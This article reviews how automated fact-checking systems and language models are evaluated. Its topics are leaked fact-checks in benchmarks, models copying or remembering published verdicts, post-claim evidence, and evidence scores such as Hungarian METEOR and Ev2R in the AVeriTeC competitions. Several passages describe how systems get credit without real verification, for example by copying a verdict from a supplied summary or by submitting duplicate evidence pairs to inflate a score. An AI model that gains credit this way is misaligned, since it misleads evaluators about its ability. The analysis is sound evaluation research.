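They also trained BERT to predict the rating from the claim and its search results. On PolitiFact, it matched 59.3% of the ratings for claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% for those without. Since 2,111 of the 2,717 test claims had leaks, the overall figure of 51.9% mostly reflects performance on those claims. On Snopes the gap was smaller, 68.7% against 57.2%, and macro-F1 was slightly higher on the claims without leaks. Most Snopes claims in the dataset are false, and the model seems to have learned to predict "false" when the evidence showed signs of a leak, which made it mislabel claims with other ratings. To check whether claims with leaks were simply easier,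 the researchers tested the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the leaks still made a difference.

### Refuting a claim by tracing its source

Deleting the leaked results doesn't produce a good test of verification, because it often leaves little evidence that could refute the claim. Of the 100 unflagged claims, only 15 had any original evidence against them, and 10 of those 15 had leaked evidence as well.

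Glockner, Hou and Gurevych think this happens because misinformation spreads where credible information is scarce. One example is the rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before anyone checked it, no credible source had written that vaccine production would not kill the sharks, since nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

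To see how common this is, the researchers read the fact-checking articles for 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images and scam websites, and sorted the rest by the main way in which the fact-checkers had refuted them:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Depends on knowing the claim's source |
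|---|---|---|
| The claimant's source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | Yes |
| Other evidence contradicted it directly | 20 | No |
| It came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| No trusted evidence supported it | 5 | No |
| Experts said it was wrong | 1 | No |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the refutation depended on knowing where the claim came from. One was that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both are about the same event, which the claim's wording doesn't reveal. Even a claim that looks checkable against official statistics may need to be traced to its source. Fact-checkers found no comparable statistics for the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, and refuted it because it relied on a ten-year-old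 document from a US aid agency.

The sample is small and the sorting takes judgement, though two of the researchers agreed on 9 of 10 claims in a pilot. If the shares are roughly right, a system that searches only with the text of the claim will often be unable to find evidence that justifies a verdict of "false". It can still match the label by finding the fact-check, remembering it, or calling every claim it can't support false. Not all automated systems have this limitation. One that can browse could open the original post and follow its links, as a reporter would, but not if the dataset contains only the text of the claim.

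### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's archive

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models under conditions that differed in how easily a model could find PolitiFact's verdict. The models, among them GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". The main results cover 6,137 claims. The researchers also tested the cheaper models on about 12,000 claims, and the scores were very similar.

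Without search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did little better, with an average gain of 0.06 where they improved on the standard versions. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. It lowered the scores of the Gemini models, which hardly ever gave a link and may not have used the search much.

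In the last condition, the researchers gave the models GPT-3.5 summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, a program fetched the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a database of 24,451. The top three included the summary of the article about that claim 96% of the time, and it usually came first. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.89. Across all models, the summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average.

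DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models can match good evidence to the right label, and that their main weakness is access to such evidence. They recommend that developers build curated collections of fact-checks and prioritize them in search. As product advice this is sound, since the models gave far more accurate answers when supplied with curated fact-checks.

The 0.90 is a poor measure of verification, though, because a model could reach it by picking the right summary out of nine and copying the verdict at the end. The score is also high enough to suggest copying. PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* gave the same rating to only 64% of the statements in Lim's study, so a system that checked each claim independently should not predict PolitiFact's rating nine times out of ten. The researchers could delete the verdict from each summary to find out how much the models gained from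 the reported facts. Removing the whole matching summary would show whether articles on related claims help.

The results with web search are open to the same doubt. This table gives the share of answers from the two GPT search models that contained a link:

| Model | Summaries supplied | Any link | Link to the matching PolitiFact article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Search | None | 63% | 44% |
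| GPT-4o mini Search | 6 | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4o Search | None | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Search | 6 | 72% | 59% |

When these models searched on their own and gave at least one link, about 70% of the answers linked to the article that contained the verdict. A link doesn't prove that the model copied the verdict, and a model can also copy without linking. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible by the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. This is good for users, but PolitiFact is itself a credible source, so we can't tell from the figure whether the models checked the claims or copied the verdicts.

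### When looking up the verdict is what the user needs

Rumours come back, as the one about Bill Gates and McDonald's fries did. A link to PolitiFact's article will probably help someone seeing the post for the first time more than a new investigation by a program would. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych also consider matching claims to existing fact-checks an important task, but a different one from refuting new claims.

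Looking up a published fact-check works only if it covers the same claim. For example, PolitiFact's "False" would be the wrong answer to the narrower claim about Gates's potato land. The rating must also still be valid, and the user should be told whose rating it is, so that they don't mistake a repeated verdict for a second opinion.

A test of lookup should measure how often the system finds the right article and how often it detects that no article fits. The database that DeVerna and colleagues built held a matching summary for almost every claim they tested, so their experiment is a good test of finding the right article but barely tests detecting that none fits. Many of the claims that users enter will have no matching article.

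### Answers from memory

Switching off web search prevents lookup, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure how much a model relies on this memory. They asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted, without giving it evidence. Then they replaced every name of a person, place or organisation, and other details such as dates, with neutral placeholders and asked again. A model that judged a claim by its general content should give much the same answer, while one that remembered the event would no longer have the details it needed to recognise it.

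| | Original claims | Names hidden | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1.000 |

Without the names, accuracy fell by only 0.03, which understates how much the model relied on them. It answered "false" to nearly everything, and its recall on supported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13. It got about 240 fewer of the 819 supported claims right but about 160 more of the 1,735 refuted ones, so the two changes mostly cancelled out. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did the same, and its recall on supported claims fell from 0.28 to 0.04.

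Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge even without any memory of the outcome. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when the names were hidden. Qwen's estimate that a claim was true dropped by 0.28 on true claims and by 0.09 on false ones, whereas GPT-2-XL's changed by almost the same amount on both. They conclude that most of Qwen's loss comes from remembered outcomes.

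The experiment shows that Qwen relied on knowledge tied to names, but it is less certain that this knowledge was about the outcome. GPT-2-XL can't stand in for a capable model that lacks hindsight, because its accuracy on the original claims, 0.606, was below that of always answering "refuted". In one example, the program that tags names mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 became the claim that some place had developed a vaccine against some person. Qwen went from complete confidence in the claim to complete rejection, but a well-informed reader in 2020 could not have judged the altered sentence either. A fairer control would be a modern model of similar ability whose training data stops just before the claims were made.

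Lu and Setiawan also tried to train the hindsight out. A language model wrote a short account of how each story had turned out, based mainly on the fact-checking article. The researchers then trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal activity, compressed to a handful of numbers, and measured how much those numbers revealed about the outcome beyond what the evidence did:

leakage = R² (outcome predicted from the numbers and the evidence) − R² (outcome predicted from the evidence alone)

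R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so a leakage of 0 would mean that the numbers carry no extra information. Adding a training penalty for any information about the outcome lowered accuracy and barely reduced the leakage. Allowing the classifier fewer numbers worked better. Going from eight to two cut the leakage on AVeriTeC from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.577. Nothing tried brought the leakage below about 0.03. Some of this is unavoidable, because how a story turned out and whether the claim was true are partly the same fact. The measure also partly picks up the label itself, because 41% of the accounts contained negations or words that hint at the verdict, although the instructions had forbidden them.

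### Evidence from after the claim

A page published after a claim can give away the verdict even if it isn't a fact-check. AVeriTeC doesn't record when each page appeared, so Lu and Setiawan looked for dates in the pages' addresses and metadata. They found a date they trusted for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence. Of these, 419 (19%) were newer than the claim, even though AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use older pages. For another 40% of the evidence, they had only the date a web archive saved the page, and for the remaining 19% they had no date.

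They then tested Qwen3-14B on each claim with two sets of evidence. One set contained up to five pieces that demonstrably existed by the date of the claim, and the other contained the five most relevant pieces regardless of date. The model's accuracy was 0.782 with the date limit, 0.844 without it, and 0.753 with no evidence.

The whole difference of 6.3 points is not hindsight, because for more than half of the claims the point-in-time version contained no evidence whatsoever:

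| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, any date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 points |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 points |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 points |

Lu and Setiawan call the 3.1 points strict hindsight, since these claims had evidence in both versions. The figure applies only to 46% of the claims, so that group contributes about 1.4 of the 6.3 points overall. The claims with no earlier evidence contribute the other 4.9. Nobody can tell how much of that is hindsight, because the extra pages may be newer than the claim or may be older pages with no date, which is common for social media posts and paywalled articles. For the same reason, the 3.1 points are an upper limit on hindsight for the claims with evidence in both versions. Lu and Setiawan also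 didn't check a sample of the recovered dates by hand.

On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, the date limit made no difference. Only 4% of its evidence is newer than the claim, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence with or without the limit. The size of the effect depends on how a dataset's makers collected evidence, so a figure from AVeriTeC can't be used to correct results on datasets in general.

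A classifier trained on Qwen's activity was also nearly unaffected by the date limit, even on AVeriTeC. The researchers attribute this to the classifier making little use of the evidence, which removing the evidence would also reveal. When they weakened its reliance on memory, later evidence began to help it, and the gap in recall on supported claims rose from 1.5 to as much as 9.7 points. Reducing one kind of leakage can therefore make another worse.

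Later evidence can also mislead a system. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych found five claims in MultiFC that were false when they were made but had since become true. A system that read the newer pages would have contradicted the label, even though its verdict was right for the present.

### Blocking fact-checks and dating pages

The easiest remedy is to remove fact-checking sites from the search results, as Sahitaj and colleagues tried. This removes only some of the leaks, because newspapers, blogs and Pinterest users repeat what fact-checkers publish. In MultiFC, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych found 2,268 claims whose leaks came only from sites that were not on their list of fact-checking sites. Blocking also doesn't stop a system from using verdicts it has memorized, and it removes a source that a real user would want the system to consult.

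A date limit on searches excludes both later fact-checks and later news, but search engines don't apply it reliably. El Lahib and colleagues (2026), cited by Lu and Setiawan, found that searches with a date filter still returned newer pages. A fixed collection of pages whose dates have been checked is safer, but takes a lot of work to build.

Researchers also have to decide where to set the date limit on evidence. Limiting it to the day of the claim is stricter than the conditions fact-checkers work under. PolitiFact published its article on the fries three days after the Facebook post, and in that time its reporter could read anything new and ask people questions. Such a limit also excludes pages from the day after a claim, which may describe facts that were public long before. If the aim is to compare a system with a professional, the day the professional finished is probably a better limit,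 provided that other organisations' verdicts on the claim are blocked as well.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Testing on new claims solves several of these problems. If a claim is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorized the verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compares language models in several languages, includes such claims. A system with web search may still find a fact-check published after the claim appeared, so ruling out lookup requires running the test before any fact-check is published. DeVerna and colleagues name this as a gap in their own study, since most of their claims were old and performance on breaking news may be worse.

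Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) ran such a test in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. Their system, RealTiCheck, uses language models to search the web and judge whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, then labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". It had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. For the new test, the researchers hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims over six days. Each claim was less than 24 hours old, and the fact-checkers used the evidence available at the time.

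The system calls a claim supported when a large enough share of the evidence backs it, and users can set the threshold. At 75%, its precision for "supported" was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. At 25%, its F1 for "supported" was 0.83 overall and 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. Part of its error on the full set may therefore come from claims on which the fact-checkers were divided.

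The scores of 0.83 and 0.81 don't show that new claims are no harder than old ones, because the 0.81 is an average over the labels and the 0.83 is the F1 for one label. The F1 for one label rises with the share of claims that carry it. If 71% of the claims were supported, a program that answered "supported" every time would also score 0.83. Using two labels makes sense for new claims, because direct refutations are often missing on the first day, but a user then can't tell from the verdict whether a claim is false or merely unconfirmed.

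Fact-checking organisations can also test chatbots on claims before publishing their own fact-checks. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) put neutrally worded questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models shortly before publishing articles on the same subjects, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. When it asked again after publication, some of the answers had become correct and cited its articles, while others were still wrong. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through the interface for developers, where the settings can differ from those in the ChatGPT app. The questions were also about fakes and false claims that Full Fact had chosen to write about, so the errors are weak evidence of how chatbots do on ordinary questions. The answers that changed are more informative, because on the old claims in a typical dataset, those chatbots would have received full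 credit for verdicts that they couldn't reach before a fact-check was published.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether a video of the war was real. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a community note, a correction written by other users, appeared under the video by 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and did so 67 times to say that the video was not authentic. Even then, it sometimes told people that the footage looked real.

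Timing may also explain why two tests from August 2026 leave different impressions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NewsGuard, which helped write the questions, had already fact-checked the stories. Full Fact, however, asked its questions before publishing its articles. The two tests also differed in subject, systems covered and probably what they counted as an error, so timing is only one possible reason.

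Low scores on new claims also need careful interpretation. Lu and Setiawan suspect that misinformation may usually spread before anyone has published good evidence against it, which would limit the score of every system that has to answer on the first day. "Not enough evidence" is the best available answer for such a claim, but a test that uses the label "false" from a later fact-check will count it as an error. Arya and colleagues avoided this by having the professionals judge each claim while it was still new.

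## How to score the evidence a system finds

Label accuracy gives a verdict that a system remembered or copied as much credit as one it worked out. A common remedy is to require the system to submit its evidence and to count the verdict only if the evidence is good enough. A careful reader can judge that, but a benchmark with thousands of claims needs a program to do it. Researchers have replaced the program several times because each version rejected good evidence or accepted bad evidence.

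### Exact matches within Wikipedia

The FEVER score is the oldest of these measures. For each supported or refuted claim, FEVER's annotators recorded one or more sets of Wikipedia sentences, each enough on its own to justify the label. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the label and the system has retrieved every sentence in at least one of the sets. If the only set has two sentences and the system finds only one, it gets no credit. Claims labelled "not enough info" need no evidence.

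A program can compare a system's evidence with the annotators' without interpreting any text, because every sentence in FEVER's copy of Wikipedia has a page title and a number. But a sentence counts as correct only if an annotator recorded it, and FEVER's annotators missed some valid evidence. This method does not work on the open web, because no annotator can list every page that supports a claim. For example, the fact that McDonald's has several potato growers in Washington state could appear on the company's website, in a local newspaper and in a farming magazine.

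### Matching questions and answers

AVeriTeC's annotators recorded their evidence as questions with answers, usually two or three pairs per claim. A system submits pairs of its own, and a program measures how similar they are to the gold ones. The measure is METEOR, which comes from research on machine translation and depends mainly on how many words two texts share. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then matches system pairs to gold pairs, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

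evidence score = highest total similarity ÷ number of gold pairs

Suppose there are two gold pairs and the system submits two pairs of its own, with these similarities:

| | Gold pair A | Gold pair B |
|---|---|---|
| System pair 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| System pair 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Matching pair 1 with A gives the highest single value, but B then adds only 0.10, for a total of 0.60. Matching pair 1 with B and pair 2 with A gives 0.80, so the evidence score is 0.80 ÷ 2 = 0.40.

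The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims on which the evidence score is at least 0.25 and the verdict matches the label. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition that used it, in which 21 teams ran their systems on the same claims. The program read only the first ten pairs for each claim, but systems still had an incentive to submit too many. In the example, a system that submitted pair 1 twice would score (0.50 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.45, more than it gets for two different pairs. When the organisers had their baseline system submit two extra copies of every question, its evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point.

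The main weakness is that METEOR compares wording. Suppose the gold pair is "How many British suppliers does McDonald's have? At least 110." A system might submit "From how many local firms does the chain's UK arm buy? No fewer than 110." The two pairs mean the same thing but share little wording beyond "how many" and "110", so the system could score below the threshold and lose credit for a correct verdict.

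Automatic scores are even lower for evidence that addresses a claim with different facts from the gold evidence. One claim in the competition was that foreign correspondents in China work in an open and free environment. The gold evidence was about the daily notices in which the Communist Party's Propaganda Department tells the media which topics to avoid. A system found a survey in which nearly half the correspondents reported interference, harassment and violence. A human rater gave this evidence top marks on every scale, but its automatic score was low.

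Bad evidence can also score highly. For a claim about changes to Britain's Highway Code, one system submitted two questions, both with the answer "No answer could be found". It still received a high evidence score, presumably because the questions repeated words from the claim. Another claim was that newly qualified teachers in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The gold figures were £21,588 and £23,720, but a system that submitted the claim's figures as evidence scored highly because the wording was so similar. The human rater also gave this evidence 5 out of 5 for covering the gold evidence.

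Members of the competing teams rated 278 samples of other teams' evidence. The rank correlation between the automatic evidence score and their ratings was 0.005 for coverage of the gold evidence and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the samples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The automatic score had therefore determined which correct verdicts counted, even though it was almost unrelated to how people rated the evidence.

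### Comparing facts instead of words

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026), in *Ev2R*, propose a measure that compares facts. A language model splits the gold evidence and the retrieved evidence into "atomic facts", which are single sentences that it can check separately. It then looks for support for each retrieved fact in the gold evidence, and for each gold fact in the retrieved evidence, with instructions to use nothing but the two texts. This gives two quantities:

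precision = retrieved facts that the gold evidence supports ÷ all retrieved facts

recall = gold facts that the retrieved evidence supports ÷ all gold facts

Their F1 score combines them in the same way as for verdicts.

Comparing facts makes it possible to match paraphrased evidence, but not different evidence that leads to the same verdict. One claim was that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from its diaspora. The gold evidence ranked Nigeria seventh, and a system's evidence ranked it sixth. Both refute the claim, but they don't match because they state different facts.

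Ev2R therefore has a second part, which the researchers call the proxy component. A small language model, DeBERTa, reads the claim with the retrieved evidence and gives each possible label y a raw score z, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

probability of label y = exp(z for y) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all labels

The proxy score is the probability of the reference label. If the evidence really refutes the claim and the label is "refuted", it should be high, whichever facts the system used. The final score is a weighted average:

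Ev2R = α × F1 + (1 − α) × proxy score

The researchers set α to 0.5, so both parts count equally.

For the claim about McDonald's fries, suppose the gold evidence has four facts and a system retrieves six. The gold evidence supports three of the six retrieved facts, so precision is 0.50. The retrieved evidence supports three of the four gold facts, so recall is 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60. If DeBERTa gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90, Ev2R is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75.

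Now suppose another system refutes the claim just as well with different facts, so its F1 is only 0.10 but its proxy score is still 0.90. Its Ev2R score is then 0.50. The proxy score limits the loss, but the second system still scores a third lower than the first because it chose sources that the annotators didn't.

Half of Ev2R is a proxy score that depends on the reference label, the same label the verdict has to match. If the label is wrong, good evidence gets a low proxy score. A system can also get a low proxy score because it found figures from a different year. For example, the gold evidence for the claim that Scotland spends more on health per head than the rest of the UK showed Northern Ireland and Wales spending more. The system found figures from 2013/14, when Scotland spent the most, so its evidence supported the claim.

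The proxy component may also give credit for evidence that plays no part in the prediction. DeBERTa takes both the claim and the evidence as input, and its training data included FEVER, where a model can often predict the label from the claim's wording. If it gave "refuted" a probability of 0.90 from the wording alone, irrelevant evidence would score 0.45, almost as much as the valid evidence in the second example. Akhtar and colleagues cite the shortcuts such models take as a reason not to rely on the proxy component alone.

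### How far Ev2R agrees with people

To test Ev2R, Akhtar and colleagues used the 278 human-rated samples from the 2024 competition. The raters had also chosen a verdict from the retrieved evidence, which made it possible to check whether that evidence led to the same verdict as the gold evidence. The table gives rank correlations with this "verdict agreement" and with the ratings for coverage and relevance. GPT-4o did the comparison of facts:

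| Measure | Verdict agreement | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Comparison with gold facts only (F1) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Proxy component only | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Ev2R is much better than Hungarian METEOR, but its correlation of 0.50 is still moderate, meaning that one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the proxy component, which reaches 0.49 alone. This is expected because the proxy component predicts whether the evidence leads to the reference label, which is much the same as what verdict agreement measures. The ratings for coverage and relevance are a more independent test, and on these the full measure does no better than the proxy component.

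The result also depends on which language model compares the facts. On AVeriTeC, the correlation with verdict agreement was 0.47 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.32 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a limited effect. Anyone who uses the measure with a different model would need to repeat the comparison with human ratings.

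The researchers also altered evidence automatically to see how the scores changed. Some alterations damaged the evidence and should lower its score, while others left its meaning intact.

| Change to the evidence | Desired effect on the score | METEOR | Ev2R precision | Ev2R recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing substantial parts | Fall | −31% | −21% | −60% |
| Shuffling all the words | Fall | −32% | −7% | −6% |
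| Repeating sentences | None | −26% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | None | −8% | −12% | −11% |
| Adding a random sentence | None | −32% | −29% | −2% |

Recall gives sensible scores when parts of the evidence are missing or repeated. But it falls by only 6% when someone shuffles the words until the text makes no sense. That is less encouraging because a reader can't check a claim against scrambled text, though the researchers count stability under damaging changes as robustness. The language model can apparently still recover the facts, or guess them from the words. Precision falls when the evidence includes a random sentence, which seems right because that sentence is irrelevant to the claim.

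### Three competitions

The organisers of the AVeriTeC competitions have changed the evidence measure as its faults became known. The 2026 edition uses claims with images.

| Year | Test claims | Evidence measure | Threshold | Winner | Winner's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,215 | Hungarian METEOR | 0.25 | TUDA_MAI | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | Ev2R recall | 0.5 | AIC CTU | 0.33 | 0.20 |
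| 2026 (images) | 352 | Ev2R recall plus image comparison | 0.3 | HUMANE | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The scores can't be compared across years. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues explain in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) that the second competition allowed only models with openly available weights, running on a single graphics processor with an average of one minute per claim. Its baseline was a slimmed-down version of HerO, the system with which HUMANE came second in 2024. The original HerO scored 0.57 in 2024, and the slimmed-down version scored 0.20 in 2025. The smaller model, the new claims and the new measure all contributed to the drop, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

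In 2024, the average score was 0.29 on both claims about numbers and claims about events. In 2025, it was 0.16 on claims about numbers and 0.30 on claims about events. The change of measure probably explains much of the gap that appeared in 2025. METEOR scores hardly differ between £22,000 and £23,720 when the rest of the sentence is the same, whereas a comparison of facts should treat the two figures as a mismatch. The organisers also think the new measure is a likely cause.

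The 2025 competition used Ev2R without its proxy component. It also left out precision, so that systems wouldn't lose points for background information the annotators had thought unnecessary. A verdict counted if recall was above 0.5, so a system had to find both gold facts if there were two, and at least two if there were three.

Recall gives every gold fact equal weight, so insufficient evidence can pass. Suppose the gold facts for the claim about fries are that Gates owns 100 Circle Farms, that 100 Circle Farms supplies McDonald's, and that McDonald's has other potato growers. A system that finds only the first two has a recall of 0.67 and passes. If it answers "refuted", it gets full credit, although nothing it found refutes the claim. The proxy component would probably detect this, because evidence that leans towards "supported" should give "refuted" a low probability.

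### When the rankings differ

Good average evidence doesn't guarantee a good final position. These are the results from 2025, with the ranks in brackets:

| Team | Ev2R recall | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.477 (1) | 0.332 (1) |
| HUMANE | 0.430 (2) | 0.271 (2) |
| Yellow Flash | 0.410 (3) | 0.253 (3) |
| FZIGOT | 0.400 (4) | 0.244 (4) |
| EFC | 0.352 (6) | 0.205 (5) |
| Checkmate | 0.337 (7) | 0.204 (6) |
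| Baseline | 0.336 (8) | 0.202 (7) |
| OldJoe | 0.388 (5) | 0.152 (8) |

OldJoe found more of the gold evidence than three of the other systems did but finished last. It may have given worse verdicts, or its recall may have been very high on some claims and just below the threshold on others, but the averages aren't enough to tell which.

Yellow Flash is the team name of Sanctuary, which had higher label accuracy than AIC CTU when Usmanova and colleagues tested both. In *SANCTUARY* (2025), Dharamvaram and Hakak compare label accuracy with the AVeriTeC score more directly, by running two versions of their system on the same 100 development claims:

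| Language models in the system | Label accuracy | Ev2R recall | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | 0.611 | 0.33 |

The version with Qwen and Phi-4 gave more correct verdicts, but only 54% of them came with enough of the gold evidence, compared with 65% for the Gemini version. With 100 claims, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish which version is better. It does show that a developer might choose a different version depending on the measure used.

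Something similar may have happened in 2024. On the development claims, HerO had slightly higher label accuracy than TUDA_MAI's system, InFact. On the test claims, InFact scored 0.63 and HerO 0.57, even though HerO's average evidence score was slightly higher. The mix of labels partly explains InFact's lead. HerO did better on supported claims, but about two-thirds of the test claims were refuted, and on those InFact scored 0.73 to HerO's 0.62.

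The human ratings from 2024 suggest yet another order. AIC CTU and TUDA_MAI shared first place for coverage, with 4.1 out of 5. But HUMANE, second in the competition, got 2.8 and was joint fifteenth of 21, while the team that finished last in the competition was sixth with 3.3. The organisers found that the top teams also did well with the raters, with minor shifts, but HUMANE's drop and the last team's rise aren't minor. They could be noise, since each average rests on only about 13 samples.

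The AVeriTeC score also has some of the same faults as label accuracy. One team, Papelo, prevented its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" because its model predicted these labels too often. The system scored 0 on claims with those labels and still came fifth of 21. In 2025, no system scored above 0.1 on either label.

The competitions also make searching easier than it would be for a new claim. Most teams in 2024, and all in 2025, took their evidence from a collection of web pages that the organisers had prepared for each claim. The organisers built each collection partly by searching with the annotators' questions and answers, which a system would not have for a new claim, and they added the gold pages. In a check on 20 claims, the full set of searches found complete evidence for 19, while searching with the claim alone did so for 6.

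### Evidence that includes images

In 2026, the organisers extended the competition to claims that combine text with a picture. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from six teams. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B first checked whether the text of a system's evidence matched the gold evidence. If the gold evidence included an image, Gemma then rated the system's image from 0 to 10 for similarity to the gold image, and a rating below 8 cancelled the match.

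HUMANE won with 0.5455 and ADA-AGGR came second with 0.5369, a difference of three claims out of 352. About 78% of the test claims were refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have a label accuracy of 0.78, but without any evidence it would score 0 in the competition. Giving no credit for such guessing is the main benefit of scoring evidence and verdict together, even when the method for judging evidence is crude.

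The automatic evidence score agreed only roughly with human ratings. Its rank correlation with them was 0.31 for coverage and 0.32 for relevance, while two human raters correlated with each other at 0.50 and 0.53. In 2025, the automatic score's correlations had been 0.40 and 0.24. All of these should be judged against the human figures, since no program can be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other.

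For evidence from HUMANE, the winning system, the automatic score's correlation with the coverage ratings was only 0.06, the lowest. The team had submitted only text, while some of the gold evidence included the image from the claim. The raters often thought it unnecessary to repeat that image, but the scoring program treated its absence as a mismatch. The raters also gave AIC CTU's evidence a higher average for coverage than ADA-AGGR's, 3.84 against 3.5, although AIC CTU's final score was far lower, at 0.35.

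### Whether the sources are reliable

The FEVER score did not need to assess sources, because all its evidence came from Wikipedia. On the open web the publisher matters, but neither Hungarian METEOR nor Ev2R takes it into account, so a system gets the same credit for a gold fact whether it comes from an anonymous Reddit post or official statistics. The organisers' collections for 2024 and 2025 drew heavily on medical databases and large news organisations, but Quora was also among the most common sites in the 2024 collection, and Reddit in the 2025 one.

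A simple measure of source quality is the share of cited pages that come from sites on a list of reliable publishers:

source quality = citations to sites rated reliable ÷ all citations

The finding that nearly 99% of the sources cited in DeVerna's study were credible is a result of this kind. It takes little computation and needs no gold evidence. But the rating applies to the publisher, not to the page or its relevance to the claim. A system could get full marks for citing a reliable newspaper's article about potato farming in Idaho, even though the article is irrelevant to Gates.

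The measure can also penalise the right evidence. Fact-checkers sometimes refute a claim by showing that it began on a satirical website, which makes the satirical page the most important source to cite. A system that refuted the claim the same way would get a lower source-quality score.

A reliable page also has to support what the system attributes to it. In 2024, Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 answers from each of the four leading teams, choosing ones for which a program had found no clear support in the cited page. The pages did support all of TUDA_MAI's answers, which were direct extracts, as well as 19 of HUMANE's and 17 of AIC CTU's. They supported only 12 from Dunamu-ml, the team with the best evidence score in the competition. The errors were typically mistakes in answering the question, such as taking a passage out of context. Comparing answers with the gold evidence can't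 detect such errors, because an answer can resemble the gold answer while its cited page is about something else.

### Scoring evidence without a gold answer

For a new claim there is no gold evidence, and a useful measure would work without it. Akhtar and colleagues tested one that splits the claim, instead of the evidence, into atomic facts. A language model then checks how many of them the evidence addresses:

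score = facts in the claim that the evidence supports or refutes ÷ all facts in the claim

This treats all valid routes equally, since there is no preferred route to compare them with. But the parts of a claim are rarely equally important. One AVeriTeC claim was that Joe Biden won fewer counties than Donald Trump and Barack Obama but more votes, and that this suggested fraud. The model split it into five facts: two about counties, two about votes and one about fraud. A table of election results would address the first four and score 0.80 without addressing the accusation of fraud that made the claim worth checking.

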